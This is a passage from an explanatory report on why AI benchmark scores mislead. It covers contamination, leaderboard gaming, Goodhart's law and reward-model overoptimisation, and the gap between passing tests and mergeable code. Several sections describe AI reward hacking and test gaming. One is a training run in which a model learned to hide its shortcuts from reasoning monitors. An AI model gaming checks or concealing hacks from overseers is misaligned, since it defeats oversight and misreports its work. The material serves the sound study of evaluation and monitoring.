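τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the untouched models, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks therefore put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. After equal training, the average τ was 0.76, or 88% of pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55, barely above the average for all subjects, to 0.84.

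Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from differences in what each model happened to be trained on. Statistical analysis of the scores also supports this, since a single underlying factor accounted for 70% of the variation before the extra training and 86% afterwards. A model's score on that factor rose with the amount of computing its developers had used for it.

Two features of the study probably make the method look better than it is. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so some of the agreement just reflects big models beating small ones. A buyer usually chooses between models that are much more similar. The researchers also dropped six benchmarks on which training gave odd results, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models.

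There is also an objection in principle, that people use models without retraining them. A school that buys an AI tutor will not retrain it, so it has little use for knowing which tutor would be best after retraining. Zhang and colleagues accept this and say that equal training measures a model's potential, while the ordinary test remains useful for judging whether a model is ready to use. One could also argue that preparation is part of the product. If a developer has trained its model heavily on fractions, the model is better at fractions, and a school that wants help with fractions should prefer it.

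They reply that no benchmark matches a buyer's task exactly, so every buyer has to extrapolate, and ordinary rankings predict poorly even from one test to another of the same skill. This argument is most persuasive for a company choosing a base model to adapt, because it will do the extra training anyway. The school would do better to test the finished tutors on its own material. It may have no choice, because some companies don't readily let customers retrain their models, and many newer benchmarks come without training examples.

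### Why text-prediction error is a weak guide, and what might replace it

Developers track prediction error on held-out text throughout training. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it forecasts performance on tasks, using text from 2025 that none of the models could have trained on. Rankings by prediction error agreed only modestly with benchmark rankings (average τ 0.48). After the models received equal extra training, agreement rose to 0.74. For base models, which have had no training in following instructions, even the error measured before the extra training predicted the benchmark rankings after it (0.78), compared with 0.51 for models trained to follow instructions. Instruction training tends to make a model better at tasks but worse at predicting ordinary text, which weakens the link between the two measures.

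Averaging is another weakness. The error gives every word equal weight, but a few words can decide whether a solution is right. Consider a 1,000-word solution with five decisive words:

| | Probability given to each of 995 routine words | Probability given to each of 5 decisive words | Average error | Chance of getting all 5 decisive words right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.509 | 59% |
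| Model B | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.498 | 0.2% |

Model B has the lower error because it is very slightly better at the routine words, yet it would almost never solve the problem.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tried to keep the cheapness of prediction error while looking in a better place. They show a model an expert's written solution and record what the model would have predicted at each step. The model doesn't have to solve anything, so one quick pass is enough. At each token (a word or part of a word) they compute ten statistics, such as how sure the model was, or whether the expert's token was among its top five guesses. They then average each statistic in eight ways:

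signal = Σ (weight × statistic) / Σ weight

For example, one weighting emphasises rare tokens and another emphasises places where the model's predictions were uncertain. Combining each of the ten statistics with each of the eight weightings gives 80 candidate signals. The "expert" solutions in these experiments came from strong language models, although human solutions would also work.

The researchers first tried to rank 18 models on six hard benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming. They tuned a combination of the signals on four benchmarks and used it to predict the ranking on the other two, repeating this for every possible split. The predicted rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.54 for the best single signal and 0.36 for prediction error on general web text.

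Patel and colleagues also tested whether their signals could predict which training data works best. An earlier project had trained billion-parameter models on each of 25 collections of text and shown which worked best. When measured on far smaller models, the best of the 80 signals ranked more than 85% of the pairs of collections correctly, with about a hundred-thousandth of the computing. Ordinary benchmarks run on small models needed roughly 10,000 times as much computing as the signal to do as well, because tiny models mostly guess and their scores reveal little. However, the researchers picked the best signal after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose one in advance might do worse.

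In the third experiment, the researchers used the first 80,000 steps of a single training run to predict the model's accuracy on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million. Forecasts from the new signals were off by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from prediction error and 5.5 for forecasts from the amount of computing. However, the new signals gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks.

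These results are promising, but they come from only 18 models in one experiment and one training run in another. No signal was best everywhere, and Patel and colleagues have not tried the method on open-ended writing or on agents that carry out long tasks. The method could also reward imitation, since a model trained on the writings of one of the "experts" might predict that expert's words well without being any better at the problems. And because the signals forecast a benchmark score, any flaws in the benchmark carry over to them.

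### Contamination and the retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. Its effect on a score is easy to work out in a simplified case. If a model has memorised a share s of the tasks, and would solve a share a of unfamiliar ones, then:

score = s + (1 − s) × a

A model that solves 60% of unfamiliar tasks and has memorised 20% of the benchmark will score 68%, beating a model that solves 65% and has memorised none of it. If both had memorised 20%, the better model would score 72% and rank first, though its lead would be 4 points instead of 5. Contamination therefore always inflates scores, but it distorts the ranking only when some models have memorised more of the benchmark than others.

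SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It contains 500 tasks from open-source projects, each based on a real report of a bug or a missing feature. The model receives the report and the code as it was at the time, and must write a fix. Hidden tests check whether the fix works, but not whether anyone would want to use the code. OpenAI created this version of SWE-bench in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks and removed the faulty ones.

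On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and it advised other developers to stop too. The best score had risen slowly from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures reflected the models' limitations.

Engineers audited 138 tasks from a 500-task coding benchmark that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Many of the hidden tests required a detail that the task description never mentioned, such as a specific function name, so fixes that worked were marked wrong. A model that solved every other task in the benchmark and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so the leading models had almost no room left to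 improve by solving valid tasks.

Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company judged nearly impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the description didn't mention, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the option and roughly which release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, use up to 15 turns per task to try to get three models to reveal what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced fixes or details of the task descriptions word for word in some cases.

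Flawed tests lower the scores of models that program well, while memorised answers raise them. The effect on the ranking is harder to judge, because OpenAI showed that all three models had seen some tasks but did not estimate how many each had seen. A lead of one percentage point is only five tasks, so a slight difference in exposure could decide first place. OpenAI competes on this benchmark and has an interest in how people view it, but its evidence counts against its own model as much as anyone's.

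Its proposed replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, did not last either. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. If 30% are broken, the sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points, so at least ten points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete fixes, which inflates scores, while others had tests that were too strict.

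Writing new tasks removes contamination for a while. Developers can also keep tasks private, or add harder ones as models improve. Hardt's group studied benchmarks that repeatedly add questions designed to defeat current models, and proved that progress on them can stall after a few rounds.

### Training on the format, and choosing what to submit

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on material that resembles the test questions, even if the model never sees the questions themselves. On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard now run by LMArena, visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one model on the same total amount of data but varied the share that came from the Arena. They tested the versions on ArenaHard,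 a set of 500 Arena-style requests graded by a judge model. As the Arena share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate increased from 23.5% to 49.9%, while performance on other tasks improved little.

LMArena objects that this experiment provides no evidence about the Arena itself, where people judge the responses. That is fair, but the experiment still shows how much practice in one format can raise scores on tests in that format. The raised score is accurate for similar requests but too high as a guide to anything else. The ranking also becomes less reliable when some developers have more practice material than others, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data.

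Their better-known charge concerns selective submission. The Arena let developers test unreleased models in private and publish only the result they liked. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The one model then made public ranked second on the leaderboard, according to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

Picking the best of many noisy scores overstates how good the winner is, and Singh and colleagues disagree with LMArena about how much. As a check, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted the same model twice. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two copies. LMArena answers in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this is ordinary noise, because the margins of error, around 20 points each way, overlap. The difference is ordinary noise, but a developer who can choose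 to publish the higher score still benefits from it.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from private testing. They put it at about 100 points for ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena points out that the gain depends on how much spread the simulation assumes. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, equivalent to winning 51.6% of the time instead of 50%, and says this gain disappears as new votes come in. When the gain comes only from noise, LMArena's case is stronger, so private testing probably distorts the level of scores only slightly and temporarily.

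But the versions a developer submits are not usually identical. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. If that difference is real (the margins overlap slightly here too), new votes will not remove it, because people do prefer the second version's answers. LMArena says a good benchmark should help developers find their best model in this way. That argument holds for readers who only want to know which released model wins more votes, but not for those who take the ranking as evidence of which company builds better models, because one company may have had 27 attempts and another only one. LMArena says any developer may submit as many versions as its capacity allows, but no academic laboratory tested a private model in the three months that Singh and colleagues observed.

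Both parties have a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, which enters models in the Arena, and LMArena's standing depends on people trusting its ratings. The programmer Simon Willison, who has no model on the leaderboard, thought the Arena's first public reply missed the most interesting point, that discarding the unpublished scores encourages developers to game the system and hides useful information about their other attempts. LMArena has since promised that if a developer tests more than ten versions at once, it will mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have arrived. That deals with the noise, but readers still can't see how many versions the developer tested.

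## Why does a measure get worse when systems are optimised for it?

Training a model on a leaderboard's format and publishing the best of 27 attempts are both ways of optimising for a score. The same problem arises outside AI. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular form in a 1997 article on audits of British universities, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

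The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics in the 1970s. Campbell's law holds that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it monitors. One of his examples was school tests, which are a useful sign of what pupils know until teachers start teaching to the test. The scores then become less informative, and the teaching gets worse.

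In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which optimising for a measure can make it worse. The distinction matters here because the four need different remedies.

### Four mechanisms

Regressional failure is the mildest kind. A score reflects quality plus some error, so the candidates with the highest scores tend to be lucky as well as good. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. In AI evaluation, regressional failure happens whenever a developer tests many versions of a model and keeps the top scorer, which will usually score lower on a second test.

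Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which the measure worked. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length as an example. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may be reliably better, so a model trained to grade them learns to reward length. A system trained on those grades may then write answers far longer than any the grader was trained on, where extra length no longer helps. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

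In causal failure, the measure correlates with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the measure does not advance the goal. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) illustrates this with unit tests, short programs that check whether a piece of code works. Careful programmers tend to write both good code and plenty of tests, but a model told to add tests can do so without the care that usually accompanies them.

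Adversarial failure requires a person or system that works to beat the measure. A company that chooses which of its leaderboard scores to publish is a mild case. AI agents can also work to beat a measure. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* describes an exercise in which a coding agent must make a dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds, and a script checks the result. An agent could pass by speeding up the charts, or by satisfying the script without speeding them up.

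The four types are hard to separate in practice. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* classifies unit tests in general as causal, but tests that run the code without checking its logic as extremal.

### What a winning score is worth

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Suppose that a score is the sum of true quality and noise, that the two are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Quality and noise then play interchangeable parts in the sum, so on average each accounts for half of it:

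expected quality = score / 2

If the variances differ, quality accounts for a share of the score equal to its share of the variance:

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

Now suppose a company scores 1,000 versions of its AI tutor and keeps the one that scores highest. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. The scores have variance 2, so their standard deviation is √2 and the winning score averages 4.58. The winner's expected quality is half that, 2.29.

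The company will therefore think its tutor is twice as good as it is. Picking the top scorer has still helped a lot, since a version picked at random would have an expected quality of 0, and even a perfect measure would have raised that only to 3.24. Testing more versions would keep improving the expected quality of the winner, though the gap between its score and its quality would also grow. As long as the errors are independent of quality, picking the top scorer can't be worse on average than picking at random.

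Optimisation does harm only when some versions score highly because of something that makes them worse, and the search is wide enough to find them. Suppose one version in a hundred has a behaviour, such as giving pupils the answer, that raises its score by 10 points and lowers its quality by 3.

| Versions tested | Winner's score, noise only | Winner's quality, noise only | Winner's quality if 1 in 100 has the trick |
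|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | −1.13 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −1.94 |

A company that tested ten versions would find that selection worked, and might reasonably decide to test more. With a hundred versions, the winner would usually be one that had the trick, and the company would have done better to pick one at random. Evidence that a proxy works under light optimisation is therefore weak evidence that it works under heavy optimisation.

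### The reward model experiments

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured this rise and fall in language models. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will like. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgements. Checking when it stops working would require collecting new judgements from people throughout training, which is expensive.

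The researchers avoided the expense of human judges by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

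They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself so that it produces answers the proxy scores highly. To put a number on how far either method had moved the model from where it started, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y))

Here Q(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, P(y) is the probability after optimisation, and the sum runs over all possible answers. KL is zero if the probabilities have not changed, and it grows as the model more often gives answers that it used to give rarely. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of 5.9.

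Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of KL. With the gold reward R set to zero at the start, they found:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α determines the early gains and β determines how quickly they run out. With both methods, the gold reward rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy's own score keeps rising. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain disappears at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

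The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This makes the formula more convincing than one fitted after all the results were known.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked higher. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the model being trained mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

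Noise alone can't explain the fall, because under simple noise the gold reward would have kept rising with the proxy's score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal failure, in which the optimised model produces answers unlike any the proxy learned from. They didn't expect adversarial failure from models as weak as theirs, and warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models became capable of it.

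These older experiments used models from the GPT-3 family and treated a reward model's scores as the truth, so they left out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later tested parts of the result on methods that train directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the truth and found that Gao's reinforcement learning formula still fitted, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem, so length was not the only feature the models were exploiting.

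In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to test how much the amount of data matters. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gold reward grew slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is only 1.4 times as large at 300,000 comparisons as at 600.

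Their theory also gives a limit on how far to optimise. If M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of answers in the data that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread of true quality, then:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Once the KL divergence exceeds the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, the data cannot guide further optimisation. For best-of-n, the sensible number of answers to choose from therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

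The square-root law explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. Aouad and colleagues also used no human labels and simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting stored answers instead of training a model.

### Rare, enormous errors

Developers usually try to prevent overoptimisation by adding a KL penalty, because they expect a reward model to be reliable near the answers it learned from. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this protection can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth is a familiar example of a heavy-tailed distribution, while height has a light tail.

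Suppose that an error larger than x has probability 1/x³, so that errors above 1,000 occur in one answer in a billion. A model that learned to produce such answers once in every thousand, and otherwise behaved as before, would raise its average reward by more than 1 point. The KL from this change would be only 0.013, compared with about 500 if the errors were normally distributed. With heavy-tailed errors, the model can raise its average reward without limit while KL shrinks towards zero, by producing answers with ever larger errors ever more rarely. A penalty on KL would not discourage this, and the answers would be no better than before.

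Kwa and colleagues found the same division when they modelled optimisation as keeping only the answers whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, raising the threshold eventually returns average quality to its starting level, because nearly every answer above the threshold got there by luck. If the errors are independent but light-tailed enough, average quality keeps improving. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also trace the difference to the tails of the error. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

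The theorem shows that bad solutions exist, though training may never find them. It also doesn't apply to rewards with an upper limit, such as the percentage of tests passed. But adding a limit to a reward can create a different problem. A trading system with capped rewards, for instance, would have no reason to avoid enormous losses.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model, and used one of the models to score 16,000 strings written by a language model. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result. If a model had used the highest-scoring string in 1% of its answers, its average reward would have risen by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13, a very small gain for that much divergence. But they could search only a tiny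 part of the possible text, and later reward models may differ.

This finding seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, since optimisation should never do harm when errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent. For example, a reward model that overrates long or flattering answers makes its largest errors on answers that length or flattery has made worse, like the trick in the table above. Even errors that average zero can be concentrated in answers of middling quality, and optimisation then selects those answers over the best ones.

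### A proxy for a proxy

Training a language model against every reward model would be slow, so developers compare reward models on benchmarks. In the usual test, the reward model scores two or more answers, one of which people preferred, and its accuracy is how often it scores that one highest. This accuracy is a proxy for the quality of a language model trained against the reward model, which is itself a proxy for what users want. Both proxies are imperfect. If each has a correlation of 0.7 with its target and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between accuracy and what users want is only 0.49.

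Recent evidence suggests that the link between benchmark results and the trained model's performance is weaker than that. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular user. They used six reward models to choose the best of 16 answers and to train a small language model, and a judge model graded the results. The benchmark's ranking of the reward models had a correlation of 0.26 with how well they chose answers and 0.37 with how well they trained the language model. For two earlier benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

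Ma and colleagues are too generous in calling their benchmark a "faithful predictor" of results. With only six reward models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They answer concerns about sample size by noting that they measured each reward model's accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs, but more pairs would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having six reward models.

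Part of the explanation is that accuracy counts every mistake equally, while training does not. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified version of reinforcement learning in which training pushes each answer up or down as follows:

push = probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

Mistakes about answers that the model almost never gives therefore have little effect. Some mistakes even help. Suppose a model usually gives a poor answer, sometimes a mediocre one and very rarely an excellent one:

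| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Push with true rewards | Push if the mediocre answer wrongly gets 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 70% | 0 | −0.109 | −0.007 |
| Mediocre | 29% | 0.5 | +0.100 | −0.003 |
| Excellent | 1% | 1 | +0.008 | +0.010 |

With the true rewards, training pushes up the probability of the mediocre answer about twelve times as strongly as that of the excellent one. Shang and colleagues prove that a model can then keep giving mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time. The less accurate reward model avoids this because training with it pushes up the probability of only the excellent answer. That reward model would still score lower on a benchmark, because it doesn't distinguish mediocre answers from poor ones.

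Shang and colleagues designed versions of accuracy that weight mistakes by the harm they do in training. These usually predicted the trained model's quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. Whether a mistake does harm depends on which answers the model gives at the start of training, so no fixed benchmark can be right for every model.

*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer, and it too found that accuracy was a weak predictor of training results. A score that also checked whether the reasons were sound had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on one benchmark, HelpSteer3. This makes sense because a reward model that picks the right answer for a bad reason, such as its length, will favour long, bad answers once training produces them. The result comes from the paper that introduced the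 score, so it needs repeating elsewhere.

### A case from Google

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers use this reasoning as a proxy for what the model is doing, and check it for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by an unintended shortcut. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when one training run put optimisation pressure on the reasoning itself. According to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the reasoning too.

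Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who tracked only the words would have wrongly concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

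If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This looks like causal failure, because talk of shortcuts results from taking them, and the penalty suppressed the talk rather than its cause.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

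*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is less reassuring if the tests miss cheating that a model doesn't mention.

### What helps

A developer can stop optimising before the true outcome starts to fall. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It kept the model from going as far past the peak but didn't make the peak any higher. It is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy's score doesn't show when the true outcome has peaked. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures the damage as the drop in true reward from its best point to the end of training. It also derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the drop in a simplified setting, though the rule sometimes stops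 training while the true reward could still improve. In practice, a developer probably has to measure the end metric occasionally during training, for example by testing every tenth version of a tutor with real pupils.

Using an ensemble of several reward models can reduce the errors themselves. In the earlier example, averaging four scores with independent noise would raise the expected quality of the best of 1,000 tutors from 2.29 to 2.90, out of a possible 3.24. If half of the noise variance were common to all four scores, the figure would be 2.54. If all four rewarded the same trick, averaging would not correct that error. A more cautious developer can use the lowest of the four scores, which helps when at least one reward model gives the trick a low score. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Jacob Eisenstein and others which found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.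 Reward models trained on similar data are likely to share some mistakes.

Developers can also renew the proxy by collecting fresh judgements on the optimised model's current answers and using them to train a new reward model. This addresses extremal failure because the new reward model is trained on the strange answers. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β × d × ln k to the gold reward. The calculation assumes that every round works as well as the first, so the best achievable reward with four rounds would be four times as high as with one. The researchers acknowledge that this cannot continue indefinitely. Renewal does not reduce ordinary noise, since each new reward model has its own.

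A hidden test, which nobody uses for training or selection, corrects an inflated score. If the company gave its winning tutor a second test with fresh noise, the tutor would score 2.29 on average, an unbiased estimate of its quality, instead of 4.58. But if the company retests 50 finalists and keeps the one that does best, the hidden test becomes another target and the winning score is inflated too. Hiding a test also can't remove flaws it shares with the visible one. If the same judge model grades both and gives higher scores to tutors that give the answer away, the tutor that uses this trick will win on the hidden test as well.

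## Do high scores carry over to paid work and to people using the system?

An AI system with a high benchmark score can still fail to be useful in practice in two ways. Its work may pass an automatic check but be unusable, or it may be good at the task while the people using it do no better than people without it. The best evidence of the first problem comes from programming, and of the second from a trial of medical advice.

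### From passing tests to usable code

Programming benchmarks usually grade code by running tests on it. Maintainers, who look after a software project and decide what goes into it, also want code that others can read, that comes with its own tests and documentation, and that doesn't break anything else.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the two standards. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken people between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. METR gave them to an agent, a model that works through a task by itself using software tools, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then graded the results with the tests from the original human solutions, which the agent had not seen. The agent passed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

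METR's researchers also read 15 of the solutions, and judged that none was ready to merge, meaning to add to the project. Every one had at least three of these five problems:

| Problem | Solutions that failed the tests (11) | Solutions that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
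| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the main function, the solutions that passed had much the same problems as those that failed. Four solutions are too few to be sure, but passing the tests seems to be a poor guide to what they don't check. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a solution that had passed, about a third of the time a human had taken to do the whole task. The estimate is rough, and the reviewers worked for METR, not for the projects. Both projects also have high standards, and a small company might accept the same code in an internal tool.

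METR (2026) repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Verified, this time with real maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) for 95 of its 500 tasks. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. They were not told which patches came from people.

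The averages below follow from METR's counts and from the average gap it reports.

| | Passed the tests | Maintainers would merge |
|---|---|---|
| AI patches | about 56% | about 21% |
| Original human patches | 100% | 68% |

The maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted, so some of their rejections must reflect taste or missing context. METR adjusts for this by dividing the AI acceptance rate by 68%. The adjusted rate is a little over 30%, which is still 24 points (standard error 2.7) below the test pass rate. Even then, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Someone who assumes that a model scoring 60% on SWE-bench can resolve 60% of real issues is therefore overestimating that share about twofold.

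Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't fix the problem despite passing the tests, it broke other code, or it was badly written. The mix of reasons varied between models in ways the benchmark could not show. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the number of passing patches rose from 51 to 60, while the share that maintainers would merge barely changed. Most of the improvement came from patches that had previously failed the tests and now failed only on quality.

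METR's data don't clearly show whether the gap between test scores and acceptance is widening. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, which is too large for the estimate to show a trend.

METR says the study does not show a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments, and the human patches in the comparison had already been revised this way. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. Contamination, which OpenAI found in this benchmark, may have helped the models. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and METR notes that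 more recent ones might have different results.

### Paid work outside programming

OpenAI built GDPval to cover a broader range of paid work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy, and professionals based them on work they had produced in their jobs. In OpenAI's design, experts compare the model's work with a professional's. This is slow, so published results commonly use an automatic grader instead, as *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out. Those results are a faster proxy for the expert opinion that made the benchmark attractive.

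Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations, has extended GDPval with tasks of its own. At the start of September 2026, these models led its list:

| Model | Public GDPval tasks | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

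Scores fell by between 13 and 27 points. Scores also fell when researchers rebuilt ImageNet, but the models kept their order. Here the order changed, with Claude Fable 5 last of the five models on the public tasks and first on the extended version. Harder tasks would lower every model's score but wouldn't necessarily change the order, so some models may have had more practice on material like the public tasks.

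I would not lean on the reordering, though.

The list shows only the models with the best extended scores, so the two rankings look less alike than they would across all models. Four of the five models are also within two points of each other on the public tasks. The scores themselves are uncertain, because Mercor's *The GDPval leaderboard* gives the highest score on the public tasks as 79.9%, not 86.0%. The ranking has since changed, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists the newer Gemini 4 Argon first on the extended version.

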